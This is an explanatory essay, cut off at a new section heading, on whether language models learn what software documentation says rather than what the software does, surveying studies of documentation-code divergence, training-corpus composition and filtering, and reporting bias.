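# Do language models learn what software documentation says better than what the software does?

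## What would it mean for a model to know the documentation but not the software?

Software documentation tells people what a program does and how to use it. It includes manuals, README files and the reference pages for an API (application programming interface), the set of calls through which one program uses another. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, train on this text, along with source code and the messages programmers write to each other when something breaks. Documentation is sometimes wrong about what a program does, and one hypothesis is that models then learn the documented behavior instead of the actual behavior. Such a model would correctly report what the manual says, but would repeat the manual's error when asked what the software does.

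### A program and the texts about it

A specification states what software is supposed to do. It may be an international standard, a set of formal rules or a page of plain English. The implementation is the program that runs. A divergence is a difference between how the implementation behaves and what its documentation or specification says.

Suppose a web service has a function, export(limit), that returns rows from a table of customers. According to the documentation, each call can return up to 1,000 rows, but the server stops at 100. It raises no error, so a programmer who calls export(1000) on a table of 640 customers gets 100 of them and a success status code.

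Silent caps are a normal part of API design. Google's API design guideline *Pagination* recommends that the server reduce an oversized request to the permitted maximum without returning an error. The sample code sets that maximum at 1,000, its documentation states the cap, and the response includes a token when more results remain. The invented function documents the wrong number and returns no token. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in a commercial people-search service. A search for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees returned 28,417 people when the caller wrote the range with a comma. With a hyphen, it returned 160,884, the same number as with no range at all, because the server ignored the filter and still reported success. Li and colleagues consider this more dangerous than an empty result, which would at least look suspicious.

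Users who run into the cap may file a bug report. Developers expect the report to include the observed behaviour, the expected behaviour and the steps to reproduce the problem, which *Issue Tracking Ecosystems* (2025) ranks as the most helpful element. *Why are Some Bugs Non-Reproducible?* (2021) cites a finding that about 65% of reports leave out the expected behaviour and 49% leave out the steps. A user might therefore report that export returns 100 rows without mentioning that the documentation gives another number. Somebody may then reply with a workaround, a way of getting the result despite the divergence, such as exporting the customers one month at a time.

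When a program and its documentation disagree, computer scientists usually blame the program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* attributes to Turner a distinction between describing a system and specifying it. If a system doesn't match a description, people correct the description, but if it doesn't match a specification, they correct the system, because the specification has "correctness jurisdiction" over it. Turner concedes that this is an idealisation, since people revise specifications too.

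Companies treat documentation both ways, sometimes in one conversation. In 2018 developers complained on the Google Issue Tracker that Google's photo API had begun to reject their requests. The maximum page size was now 100, but the documentation appeared unchanged and the error message did not include the new limit, so one developer found it by trial and error. Google kept the limit and corrected the documentation, but it accepted that the unhelpful error message was a fault in the program. A language model that answers "1,000" about export(limit) is wrong about the function's behaviour but may still be right about what should happen.

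### Stored knowledge and text in context

A language model learns by predicting what comes next in a passage. Training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, so that the text that actually followed becomes slightly more probable. Training doesn't check whether the passage is true. If the passage gives 1,000 rows as the maximum for export, the model becomes slightly more likely to predict 1,000, whatever limit the server actually enforces. Stored knowledge is what the model can answer after training from its weights alone, without being given a document.

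*Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) explains that a transformer (the standard design for language models) turns text in its input into temporary numerical states and uses them while it answers. Its weights do not change. A model that has never seen the export function can state its documented limit if the function's reference page is in the input.

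*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of conflict. Text supplied to the model may contradict knowledge stored in its weights, or the weights may hold contradictory knowledge, an "intra-memory conflict". The hypothesis about documentation mostly concerns the second kind. For example, a model may have learned the value 1,000 from the manual and 100 from an issue thread, and output only one of them.

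In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on invented biographies and tracked what they learned over time. The models first learned which birthplaces and employers were common overall. Their performance then plateaued at the level expected from knowing those overall patterns but nothing about any individual. They learned who was born where only after that. If software facts behave the same way, a model that has seen very little about export may already have learned that row limits are often 1,000.

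*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact appeared in the training text strongly predicted whether the language model OLMo recalled it. But the models in *LMEnt* (2025) forgot some facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times in a stretch of training, and learned some that had appeared ten times or fewer. Wording matters as well. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models recalled a fact only after training on it in several phrasings.

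### The hypothesis as four links

Stated in full, the hypothesis is a chain:

1. Divergences are common enough to matter.
2. Training text repeats the documented version more often than the actual one.
3. Models therefore learn the documented version more strongly.
4. Agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a terminal or an API over several steps, act on the documented version and fail.

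For export(limit), the figure of 1,000 would appear on the reference page, in tutorials that copy the page and in the comments of code that calls the function, while 100 might appear in one thread. A model might therefore learn the documented figure better, but this reasoning could fail in four ways. Software might depart from its documentation too rarely to matter. Programmers might complain about the cap so much that 100 becomes the better-known number. A model might have stored nothing specific and give the documented answer as a reasonable guess. And an agent usually has documentation in its input, so its failure may come mostly from what it has just read rather than from its training. Experiments such as *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), which gave agents slightly wrong documentation for real APIs, are relevant to the last possibility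 but do not address the second or third.

The middle of the chain predicts documentation bias, which means that when the documentation and the software differ, the model gives the documented answer more often than the one that matches what the software does.

### Errors that resemble documentation bias

Outdated knowledge is the easiest problem to confuse with documentation bias. Training text contains a lot of code written for earlier versions of libraries, and *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) gives this as the reason models still recommend deprecated functions. Suppose export returned 1,000 rows until version 2, which returns 100, as its documentation says. A model that still answers 1,000 contradicts both the current documentation and the server, and newer training text should correct it. Under documentation bias, the current documentation is itself wrong, and newer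 text may only repeat the error. The same wrong answer can be an example of either problem, depending on when the model gives it. In the few days before Google corrected its photo documentation, a model that gave the old limit would have been repeating the documentation, but a week later the same answer would have been out of date.

Researchers can tell these errors apart. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven older models, including CodeLlama and GPT-4o mini, descriptions of library changes made after the models were trained. Models fell back on the old API in 16.4% of the cases where they failed to adopt the change. When they called the right API but the code still crashed, 16% of the failures came from a wrong assumption about how that API behaves, such as what type of value it returns. These wrong assumptions are more like documentation bias than falling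 back on the old API is, but here the documentation was correct and the crash revealed the error.

Models also call APIs that do not exist. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) explains that in Python, an invented library raises a missing-module error, and an invented function raises an attribute or import error. In *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* (2025), the programmer Willison argued that these errors are the least harmful because they show up as soon as anyone runs the code, and that mistakes neither the compiler nor the interpreter catches are a greater risk.

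Package names are an exception to Willison's rule. Churilov (2026) found in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. Within six months, someone had registered about 1% of the invented names. Once a name is registered, the install command can succeed and may install malware.

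The export function's failure is quiet by Willison's distinction, because the function exists, the call is valid and the 100 rows are real customers. Even running the code may not reveal the 100-row cap, for instance if the test table has 60 rows. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, measured how much such tests miss. They took documented changes in Python, Node.js and SQLite, including quiet ones where every call succeeds and only the result differs, and built every possible repair from menus of code fragments. A check on typical inputs let through 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input, written from the release note to exercise the changed behaviour, cut that to 6.5%. For export, that input would be a table of more than 100 rows, but an undocumented cap has no release note from which a tester could work this out.

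Plain ignorance is harder to detect from the answer alone. A model that has stored nothing about export will usually still give a number, which can match the documentation by coincidence. The documented figure, 1,000, is a likely guess because it is round and appears in Google's sample code.

### An illustrative index

A simple index can put a number on documentation bias. It is an illustration, and no established benchmark uses it. Collect 100 known divergences and ask a model about each one closed-book, meaning without documentation, code or tools. Count the documented answers (D) and the actual answers (A), and compute

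(D − A) / (D + A)

The index runs from −1, when the model always gives the actual behaviour, to 1, when it always gives the documented one. With 55 documented answers, 25 actual answers and 20 others, the index is 30/80, or 0.375. The formula leaves out the other answers, so any report of the index should also give their number. A model with 11 documented answers, 5 actual ones and 84 others would also score 0.375, but based on much less evidence.

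The questions have to be about the software's behaviour. Someone who knows about the cap might still answer 1,000 when asked for the maximum limit of export, because that is the official figure. It is clearer to ask how many rows export(1000) returns from a table of 5,000.

*Code-QA-Bench* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and Gemini-3.1-Pro on questions about ten well-known Python projects. The models answered each question once closed-book and once with access to the code, which raised their scores by an average of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. The questions did not target cases where the documentation and the software differ, so the results don't show which of the two a model's stored knowledge matches more closely.

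The arithmetic also has a precedent in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre and colleagues, 2021), which replaced the answer in a passage with a substitute and counted how often a model still gave the original. Its memorization ratio is the number of original answers divided by the number of original and substitute answers combined. If documented answers count as the originals and actual answers as the substitutes, the index equals twice that ratio minus one. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that the ratio cannot distinguish a model that prefers the substitute from one that doesn't know the original answer. Longpre and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only questions that the model had answered correctly before the swap.

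The equivalent safeguard for software is a matched set of questions about functions whose documentation is correct. Suppose all 100 divergences are row limits like export's, documented as 1,000 but actually 100. The matched set would then contain 100 similarly popular functions that stop at 100 rows and are documented correctly. If the model answers 1,000 for 55 of these and 100 for 25, it tends to give 1,000 for row limits in general, and the score of 0.375 is no evidence of documentation bias. If it answers 100 for 70 of them and 1,000 for only 10, it can evidently learn a low limit when the documentation states one, so a general tendency to guess 1,000 would poorly explain its preference for 1,000 at the divergences.

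## How often does software depart from its documentation?

To compute such an index, a researcher would first have to find 100 divergences between software and its documentation. How hard that is depends on how common they are. Several research groups published counts in 2025 and 2026, but the counts are hard to compare, partly because programs and their documentation disagree for different reasons.

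### Causes of divergence

The simplest cause is a bug. SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, has a function called i0 whose result grows almost as fast as e^x. For an input of 713, the correct result is about 6.71 × 10^307, which just fits into the standard number format, but SciPy returned infinity. *Harnessing LLMs for Document-Guided Fuzzing of Python Libraries* (Duan, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) traced the fault to code that computes e^x, which is too large to store for this input, before scaling it down. Developers of NumPy, TensorFlow and PyTorch confirmed the same bug in their libraries. Once developers fix a bug like this, the software matches its documentation again, so a model that learned the documentation is also right about the software.

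A specification can also leave a case open, so two programs can comply with it and still behave differently. In 5G mobile networks, the core network can tell a base station to end some of a phone's data sessions, listing each by number. The standard has no rule for a number whose session is no longer active. Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, tested this case on two open-source 5G programs. OpenAirInterface skipped the outdated number and ended the other sessions on the list. srsRAN rejected the command and disconnected the phone entirely. Neither program contradicts the standard, so a model has no documented answer to give, and if it predicts the same outcome for both programs, it will be wrong about one of them.

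Documentation goes out of date when developers change the code and forget to update the text. *READU* (Baek, Krampf and Pradel, 2026) gives an example from the Linux kernel, where developers renamed a field from mmap to mmap_prepare but left the old name in a how-to guide for driver developers. Older driver code also uses the old name, so a model could learn it from both the guide and the code.

Some departures look deliberate. An attacker can cut someone else's internet connection by forging a reset message. Under RFC 5961, one of the numbered documents that define internet protocols, a computer should answer a suspicious reset with a challenge to the sender. *Uncovering Gaps Between RFC Updates and TCP/IP Implementations* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the operating system NetBSD 9.4 sends no challenge and drops any reset that lacks the exact sequence number it expects. This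 is probably a design choice, although the paper doesn't give the developers' reasons.

Behaviour can also depend on the hardware a program runs on. PyTorch's histc function counts how many values fall into each of several ranges. Duan and colleagues cite earlier work that found it counts invalid values (NaN, "not a number") differently on an ordinary processor and on a graphics processor. A description of histc that doesn't mention this difference can be right for at most one of the two processors.

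### Tools offered to agents

The largest counts of mismatches between software and its documentation concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that programs called servers use to offer tools to agents. Each tool has a name, a list of inputs and usually a plain-language description. An agent chooses tools from this information without seeing the code, and MCP has no built-in check that the information matches the code.

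*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers written in Python. The descriptions of 1,907 tools (9.9%) did not match their code, and 775 servers (35%) had at least one such tool.

Their program, DCIChecker, compares a tool's description with its code without running the tool. It collects the code by following calls to helper functions up to three levels deep. It then prompts Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice, asking once whether the description and code are consistent and once whether they are inconsistent. The wording makes a large difference. On a sample of real tools, asking only the first question found just 47% of the mismatches. Asking only the second found all of them, but about a fifth of the mismatches it reported were false. When the two answers conflict, DCIChecker prompts the model to compare the reasons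 for each and choose one.

Shi and colleagues checked 400 of the results by hand, 200 that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed. It had wrongly flagged eight tools and wrongly passed five. The wrong passes affect the total more, because DCIChecker passed about 15,100 tools in the full collection. If the same error rates held there, about 2,200 tools would have mismatches. That is 13% of the 17,030 tools that had a description to check; the other 2,170 had none. Five errors are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that 9.9% is too low.

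The mismatches fall into seven types. A tool may do less than its description claims, do more, do something else, or have a description too vague to show what the tool does. These four types made up 75.2% of the mismatches. The other three, which made up the remaining 24.8%, were side effects missing from the description: changing files or settings, using a lot of computing resources, or sending data elsewhere. One tool was described as providing weather forecasts but looked up exchange rates. Another was described as asking the user for approval before submitting orders to an exchange, but its code submitted them without asking.

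The most common type of mismatch, at 35.4%, was a description that claimed too much. This affected about 675 tools, or 3.5% of all those collected. These cases are close to what the hypothesis describes, because the description gives a definite answer and the code does something else. A description that only omits a side effect contains no false statement for a model to repeat.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, covered more servers with a rougher method. They gathered 10,831 servers by March 2025 and had GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, compare descriptions with code and categorize the problems. They report that 3,449 servers had a description that gave a parameter the wrong meaning, and 3,093 had one that left out what a tool returns. Those would be 32% and 29% of the servers, but the paper also calls the same figures "cases", so it isn't clear whether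 a server with several faulty tools counts once. Only the first problem is a plain divergence between description and code, since a missing return description leaves the agent to guess without telling it anything false.

GPT-4o mini's labels may also be inaccurate. When Wu and colleagues used the same model to compare internet standards with operating system code, it found nearly all the real inconsistencies, but 47% of those it reported were false. Comparing a short tool description with its code may be easier, but the count of 3,449 is still much less reliable than Shi's 1,907.

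### Network standards

Gaps in a specification are harder to find than contradictions because they leave no wrong sentence to spot. Dang and colleagues built a system called SpecLens to look for such gaps in 5G standards. These standards define the format of each message in a formal language but describe what the receiver should do with it in ordinary English. As a result, many messages are correctly formatted but have no clear rule for handling them.

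SpecLens treats the receiver as a machine that is always in some state, such as "connected, with two sessions active". For a state s and an incoming message m, let Δ(s, m) be the set of next states that the standard allows. If the set has exactly one member, the standard determines the next state. Dang and colleagues call the case a gap if the set is empty and a fork if it has two or more members.

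SpecLens takes one procedure at a time, gathers the relevant sections and the clauses they refer to, and asks a language model to find messages whose handling is unclear. The model then lists two to four behaviours that the text permits. An ordinary program compares these behaviours and drops the case if no difference between them could be observed from outside. For each remaining case, SpecLens designs a test that researchers can run on real implementations.

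GPT-5.4 mini produced 197 findings in this way from 36 procedures. A review of the code confirmed that OpenAirInterface and srsRAN handle the case differently in 40 of them. Two experts compared the other 157 with the standards, and both accepted 145 (105 forks and 40 gaps), which brings the accepted total to 185.

Dang and colleagues ran tests and found 60 cases in which the two programs behaved observably differently. In 32 of these, the programs took conflicting actions, such as one accepting a message that the other rejected. The tests also used findings from two other models, so the 60 are not a share of the 197. The results also don't give a rate for the standards as a whole, because nobody knows how many unclear cases SpecLens missed.

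Older standards have gaps too. The Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses, dates from the 1980s. One of its standards requires a server to raise a serial number after an update but doesn't specify the amount. After a single update containing three changes, the DNS programs BIND and Knot raised the number by one, and Technitium raised it by three.

Wu and colleagues studied whether operating systems are updated when a standard changes. They compared eight RFCs about TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic, with seven operating system versions drawn from Linux, Android, FreeBSD, NetBSD and OpenBSD. For each of the 56 combinations, they determined whether the code matched the standard. They then gave a language model the revised parts of each standard and the code that seemed relevant, and compared its verdicts with their own.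 With GPT-4o, the method found 15 inconsistencies. Its reported recall of 83.3% implies that there were 18 in total, or about a third of the combinations.

Many of the 15 inconsistencies are delays or omissions. All seven systems complied with the three oldest RFCs. Seven of the inconsistencies come from Linux 2.6.39 and 3.6, released in 2011 and 2012, and three of those seven concern RFCs published after that version of Linux. Six of the 15 are the same missing feature, an optional way to authenticate connections. A system without it falls short of the RFC, but its own manual may never have listed the feature.

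### Python libraries

Duan and colleagues tested widely used libraries by fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to find failures. Their tool, VistaFuzz, uses a language model to turn each function's documentation into a list of permitted types, shapes and values. VistaFuzz checks the list against the function's actual parameters, then spends 60 seconds generating inputs that fit the list. It flags crashes, as well as results such as infinity or NaN that conflict with the documentation.

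Duan and colleagues ran it on 7,718 functions in 12 libraries and reported 74 problems. Developers confirmed 47 as bugs and had fixed 38 of them by publication. That is one confirmed bug per 164 functions, far below the rate of mismatches among MCP tools.

The real rate of divergence must be higher, though. VistaFuzz cannot detect results that look normal but are wrong, such as export(1000) returning 100 rows. It also misses many bugs of the kind it looks for, finding 12 of 27 known crashes and faulty infinities or NaNs in PyTorch and TensorFlow.

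An earlier study by the same group covered 330 functions in OpenCV, a library for processing images. Poorly documented functions, whose documentation left out types or permitted values, made up 9.7% of those tested but had 29.4% of the bugs. Their bug rate was nearly four times that of the other functions. These percentages probably come from small counts, since 9.7% of 330 is 32 functions and 29.4% could be as few as five bugs out of 17. Neglected functions may simply have both worse documentation and worse code. The result is also weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it appears, because a model can't learn a wrong value from documentation that gives no value.

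### Tools and calls

All these figures are counts of tools, servers, functions or standards, not calls, so they don't give the chance that a program or an agent will run into a divergence. SciPy's i0 counts as one faulty function, but the overflow affects only inputs between about 710 and 714, which few programs use. The weather tool that looks up exchange rates is wrong on every call, but perhaps nobody calls it. An agent's risk also depends heavily on which servers it uses, because 183 servers (8%) had 60% of the mismatched tools in the study by Shi and colleagues.

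The MCP rates are also weak evidence about established software. Anyone can publish an MCP server, and independent developers or research teams write most of them. The servers are newer than the standard libraries and get less maintenance.

Baek and colleagues show that projects can differ widely in how many documentation errors they introduce. Their tool READU compares each code change with the project's documentation and with outside facts, such as whether a link still works. They ran it on the latest 1,000 changes in each of six popular projects and confirmed by hand that 244 of its alerts were new documentation errors. Ollama and AutoGPT, two AI projects from 2023, had 120 and 75. Linux had 26 and TensorFlow had three. Only 81 of the 244 were cases where the documentation no longer matched the code, and the rest included broken links and missing features. READU looks only for errors that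 a change introduces, so these counts exclude any that were already there.

This pattern is a problem for the hypothesis because the measured rates are highest for MCP servers, while models have probably read far more about NumPy or TensorFlow than about a typical MCP server. Agents also read MCP descriptions in their input, so the rate for popular libraries is more relevant to the claim about stored knowledge. Fuzzing gives only a lower bound on that rate.

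## Does training text hold more documentation than bug reports?

The second link in the hypothesis is that training text repeats the documented version of a program's behaviour more often than the actual one. The companies behind the leading models don't publish their training data, so the evidence has to come from the few models with open training data. *Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues, 2026) looked at the 50 best models on the coding benchmark EvalPlus in October 2025 and found only two. Both were versions of StarCoder2, a family of coding models from 2024.

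### StarCoder2's training text

The largest StarCoder2 model trained on 913 billion tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Name of the Stack v2*, break the total down by source. The parts most relevant to documentation are:

| Source | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|
| Code repositories, including Markdown files | 775.48 |
| Pull requests | 19.54 |
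| Jupyter notebooks with text, code and output | 14.74 |
| GitHub issues | 11.06 |
| Stack Overflow | 10.26 |
| Crawled documentation | 1.6 |

On GitHub, a code-hosting site, an issue is a thread where users report bugs, ask questions or request features, and a pull request is a proposed change to the code, together with its discussion. Stack Overflow is a question-and-answer site for programmers. These three sources total about 41 billion tokens, about 25 times as many as the crawled documentation. Taken alone, these figures contradict the premise that training text holds more documentation than bug reports.

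Most of the documentation is probably in the first row, though. That row includes Markdown, the plain-text format programmers use for README files and many manuals. Lozhkov and colleagues cut web pages down to 100 GB but kept about 244 GB of Markdown, because they expected Markdown to contain more documentation. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 60 billion tokens, around 1.5 times as many as in the issues, pull requests and Stack Overflow combined. Some of the Markdown will be course notes, blog posts and to-do lists, but they don't estimate how much.

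The code files also contain documentation, because many functions begin with a docstring, a short description of what the function is supposed to do. Docstrings count as code in the table. The last row covers only what the team collected separately, such as reference pages for popular libraries, 23 documentation websites and 3,541 free programming books.

The discussions contain less about divergences from the documentation than their size suggests. Each pull request includes code it changes, which takes up some of the 19.54 billion tokens. Many issues aren't bug reports. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026), for example, describes sorting GitHub issues into bugs, feature requests, questions and other issues. Even a bug report may describe a crash that doesn't contradict the documentation.

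The notebooks contain more evidence of actual behaviour than one might expect, because they include text, code and the output the code produced when its author ran it. If someone called export(1000) on a large table and printed the number of rows returned, the notebook would record 100, even if the author never noticed the problem.

### What the filters remove

Lozhkov and colleagues removed much of the raw discussion before training. If their filters removed reports of odd behaviour more often than other text, that could matter more than the totals. Nobody appears to have tested whether they did, but the filter rules give some indication.

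The team first deleted issues with a message under 200 characters and cut the middle out of very long comments, which removed 17% of the volume. A report that said only "export(1000) returns 100 rows, is that intended?" would fall well below the limit, while one with steps to reproduce the problem would usually pass. Short reports are common. In *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts*, Peña and Herbold (2026) collected GitHub issues and pull requests with a median length of 71 tokens, or perhaps 300 characters, after the code was masked.

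Removing bots' comments eliminated another 3% of issues, probably with little effect on first-hand complaints. The team then used the number of people in a conversation as a sign of quality. They kept issues with at least two participants, and kept an issue with one participant only if its text was under 7,000 characters and it had no more than ten events. These rules removed 38% of the remaining issues. Among issues that nobody answered, they would drop a long investigation of a quirk but keep a medium-length complaint.

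Peña and Herbold filtered more strictly, keeping only the 108.1 million of 590.7 million issues and pull requests that had any activity after the original post. That rule would drop an unanswered report about export, whatever its length. They also kept only the title and opening text, which would leave out a workaround posted in a reply, even in a busy thread.

StarCoder2's filter for pull requests may do more damage, because it drops any that the maintainers didn't approve or merge. Suppose someone proposes a change that lets export return 1,000 rows, as documented. If the maintainers merge it, the software then matches its documentation, and the model trains on a discussion of a fault that no longer exists. If they reject it because the server couldn't handle the load, the mismatch remains, and the filter removes the discussion that explains it. The same explanation might still be in the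 training data if it also appeared in an issue thread, since issues had no such rule.

The team also limited how many pull requests came from each project. A project's only pull request had an 80% chance of being kept, while a project with more than 1,000 kept only 100. Large projects, which have the most discussion, therefore lost the greatest share of it.

Lozhkov and colleagues dropped every Stack Overflow question with fewer than three answers. Of all the filters, this one seems the most likely to remove descriptions of quirks. A question about how to read a file line by line can attract many answers, but a question about one parameter of one function may get a single reply, from someone who had the same problem.

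### Newer corpora

The Stack v2, the dataset behind StarCoder2, was still the "current industry standard" according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). Some newer collections give discussion a larger share. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered openly licensed text and trained the Comma models on a filtered version of it. GitHub threads made up 6.1% of the main training mix, Stack Exchange 13.5% and code from The Stack v2 13.0%. Stack Exchange includes Stack Overflow but also sites about subjects such as cooking, so not all of that 13.5% concerns software. Kandpal and colleagues had no three-answer rule and kept 93% of the Stack Exchange documents.

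Comma's training ended with a short "cool-down" on sources that the team considered high-quality. The team kept Stack Exchange, at 15.0% of the text, but dropped the GitHub threads. It also kept 655 design documents for the Python language, which count as specifications here, though they made up only 0.02% of the text.

Other developers add discussion late in training. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) describes a dataset of 68.6 billion tokens built from 10 million pull requests, more than three times StarCoder2's total for pull requests. *OctoLong* (2026) lists about 2.3 million samples of GitHub issues and pull-request discussions in its mix. General web text is a larger source than any of these, at 4.28 trillion tokens in *daVinci-LLM* (2026). This web text contains manuals, tutorials and forum threads in unknown proportions.

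The filters for code have also changed and now tend to select for teaching value. *SmolLM2* (2025) used the language model Llama 3 to score programs from 0 to 5 for a dataset called Stack-Edu. Valid code earns one point even if it covers "niche concepts". The third point requires good structure and some comments, and the fourth is for programs that resemble a school exercise or a tutorial. Kandpal and colleagues used the same process with a lower threshold, to keep "educational and well-documented code". This filter and their others reduced the code from 4,775 GB to 260 GB. Stack-Edu supplies 10% of the 100 billion tokens in a late training stage of *Olmo 3* (2025).

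This kind of selection probably favours the documented version. Tutorials usually call a function as its manual describes, on small, tidy inputs, and well-documented code has more docstrings by definition. A production script that exports customers one month at a time to get around the cap looks more like a niche concept. The script could still score well if its author explained the workaround in a comment.

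Machine-written training text may also repeat documentation. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus of 10.6 trillion tokens that supplements raw code with summaries, explanations, and questions with answers. An explanation generated from a function's name and docstring will restate the documented behaviour, while one based on careful analysis of the code might state the actual behaviour. The report gives no figures on which happens more often.

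### Tokens and repetitions

Total tokens are a poor measure of what a model will learn about one function. How often a fact appears strongly predicts whether a model recalls it, so it is more useful to count how many times each version of a behaviour appears. Suppose 100 tutorials and code comments each use 20 tokens to say that export returns up to 1,000 rows, and one thread uses 2,000 tokens to discuss the actual cap. Both versions take up 2,000 tokens, but the documented one appears in 100 times as many places.

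The thread will probably mention 100 several times, which narrows the gap a little. But if it also gives 1,000 as the expected result, it adds to the count for the documented version.

Removing duplicates narrows the gap further. Lozhkov and colleagues grouped files whose wording largely overlapped and kept one from each group. If 50 projects copied a reference page word for word, about one copy would remain, but tutorials that explain the limit in their own words would all stay. Those tutorials are likely to matter more, since models recall a fact better after reading it in several phrasings.

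No published study appears to have counted documented and actual versions of the same behaviour in a training corpus. In the nearest measurement, Al-Kaswan and colleagues searched The Stack v2 for the faulty and corrected versions of 16,899 single-statement bugs from Java projects. Their search tool stores compressed fingerprints of 50-character sequences sampled at intervals from the corpus, so they extended short statements with surrounding code until each query was long enough to match reliably.

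The corpus contained neither the buggy code nor the fix for 67% of the bugs, only the fix for 14%, only the buggy code for 7%, and both for 13%. When it contained just one version, that version was the fix twice as often. A fix is closer to what the developers intended, so this mildly supports the premise. The models still wrote the bug more often than the fix, but that concerns how they learn from the text rather than what the text contains. The study also records mainly whether a version appears at all, because its tool underestimates the number of copies. Fixed code also isn't documentation, since it shows what the program does after the repair, and the manual can still be wrong.

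The 67% may be the most useful figure for the hypothesis. If most small bugs and their fixes are missing from a corpus this large, the facts about an obscure function may be missing too, and a model's answers about that function would be guesses.

The Stack v2 and the Common Pile are public, so researchers could take known divergences between documentation and behaviour and count the documents that state each version. Those documents would be hard to identify because a number like 100 appears in many unrelated passages, and a person or a reliable model would have to decide whether each passage is about export's row limit.

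### Reporting bias

The strongest argument against the premise is reporting bias, the tendency of people to write about what is unusual and leave out what everyone knows. People post when something goes wrong but rarely when an export returns the 50 rows they asked for, so failures should make up a larger share of the text than of actual use.

*The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) studied reporting bias with colours. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". A colour word accompanied 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, compared with 20.3% for objects such as shirts that can be any colour.

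Crowd workers rated how often 521 common objects have each of 11 colours. For objects with one typical colour, the predictions of language models such as GPT-2 and RoBERTa had an average correlation of 0.63 with the colours mentioned in the books, but only 0.40 with the workers' ratings. The models had mostly learned how people write about colours. If the same is true of software, models should learn the failures that people complain about better than the ordinary behaviour.

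Larger models did better. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, gave the same task to GPT-3 and PaLM, with five worked examples in the prompt. On objects with one typical colour, the smallest PaLM model (8 billion parameters) chose the right colour 53.0% of the time, and the largest (540 billion) did so 80.8% of the time. Picking each object's most frequent colour in Google Books gives 43.9%. Across all objects, PaLM's correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.53 to 0.66 as the model grew, while its correlation with Google Books colour frequencies fell from 0.62 to 0.60.

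These models are old. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that they compared the predictions with counts of two- and three-word phrases in books, not in the models' own training text. A larger model may simply have memorised longer passages that state an object's usual colour.

This result could point either way for software. A large model might infer the actual limit from scattered hints, as PaLM seems to have done with colours, or it might treat a complaint about export as an exception and learn the documented figure as the normal case. Software may also provide far fewer hints, since a row cap may appear in only one thread while bananas appear in a vast number of passages.

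Software also differs from fruit in that people write manuals for it. Documentation is meant to state ordinary behaviour, including things that no user would bother to mention. Reporting bias therefore leaves a much smaller gap here than in ordinary writing, at least for functions with a proper reference page.

Whether more text about a failure makes a model more accurate also depends on how often the failure happens. The overflow in SciPy's i0 function affects only a narrow range of inputs, so a lot of text about it could make a model predict failures for inputs where the function works. The cap on export affects every large export, so more text about it would make the model more accurate.

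But people can only report failures they notice, and a silent cap, unlike a crash, may go unnoticed for years. When a failure is visible and the library is popular, reporting bias is a good reason to doubt that training text favours the documentation. It is a weaker reason when the failure is silent.

### The program's own code

If export is open source, a corpus may also contain its code. The code determines the cap, so a model trained on it has in some sense been trained on the right answer. But the code may not state that answer in one place. The function might contain min(limit, MAX_ROWS), with MAX_ROWS set to 100 in a separate settings file, and a reader has to combine the two to learn what export(1000) returns.

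StarCoder2's training made this harder. Lozhkov and colleagues shuffled each repository's files and trained mostly on stretches of about 4,000 tokens, so the function and the settings file could easily fall into different stretches. The model might then learn to predict both lines without connecting either to the number of rows a user gets.

Training text doesn't include the code of many programs. Commercial services such as Google's photo API run on private servers, so outsiders can write only about what they observe. Other code is excluded because of its licence. Lozhkov and colleagues left out code under copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. But their list of documentation websites includes those of Linux, the GCC compiler and the QEMU emulator, all copyleft projects. StarCoder2 therefore trained on their manuals but should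 have trained on little of their official code, apart from copies that had lost their licence information. Linux and GCC also handle most bug reports outside GitHub, so the issue data would not have made up for the missing code.

Even when the training data includes a program's code, that code may be out of date. Al-Kaswan and colleagues cite a finding that 17% of the files in The Stack v2 have a newer version, and that about 17% of those newer versions fix a bug, so roughly 3% of all the files lack an existing bug fix. A model could learn exactly what an outdated file does and still describe the current program incorrectly.

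## When training texts disagree, which version does a model learn?

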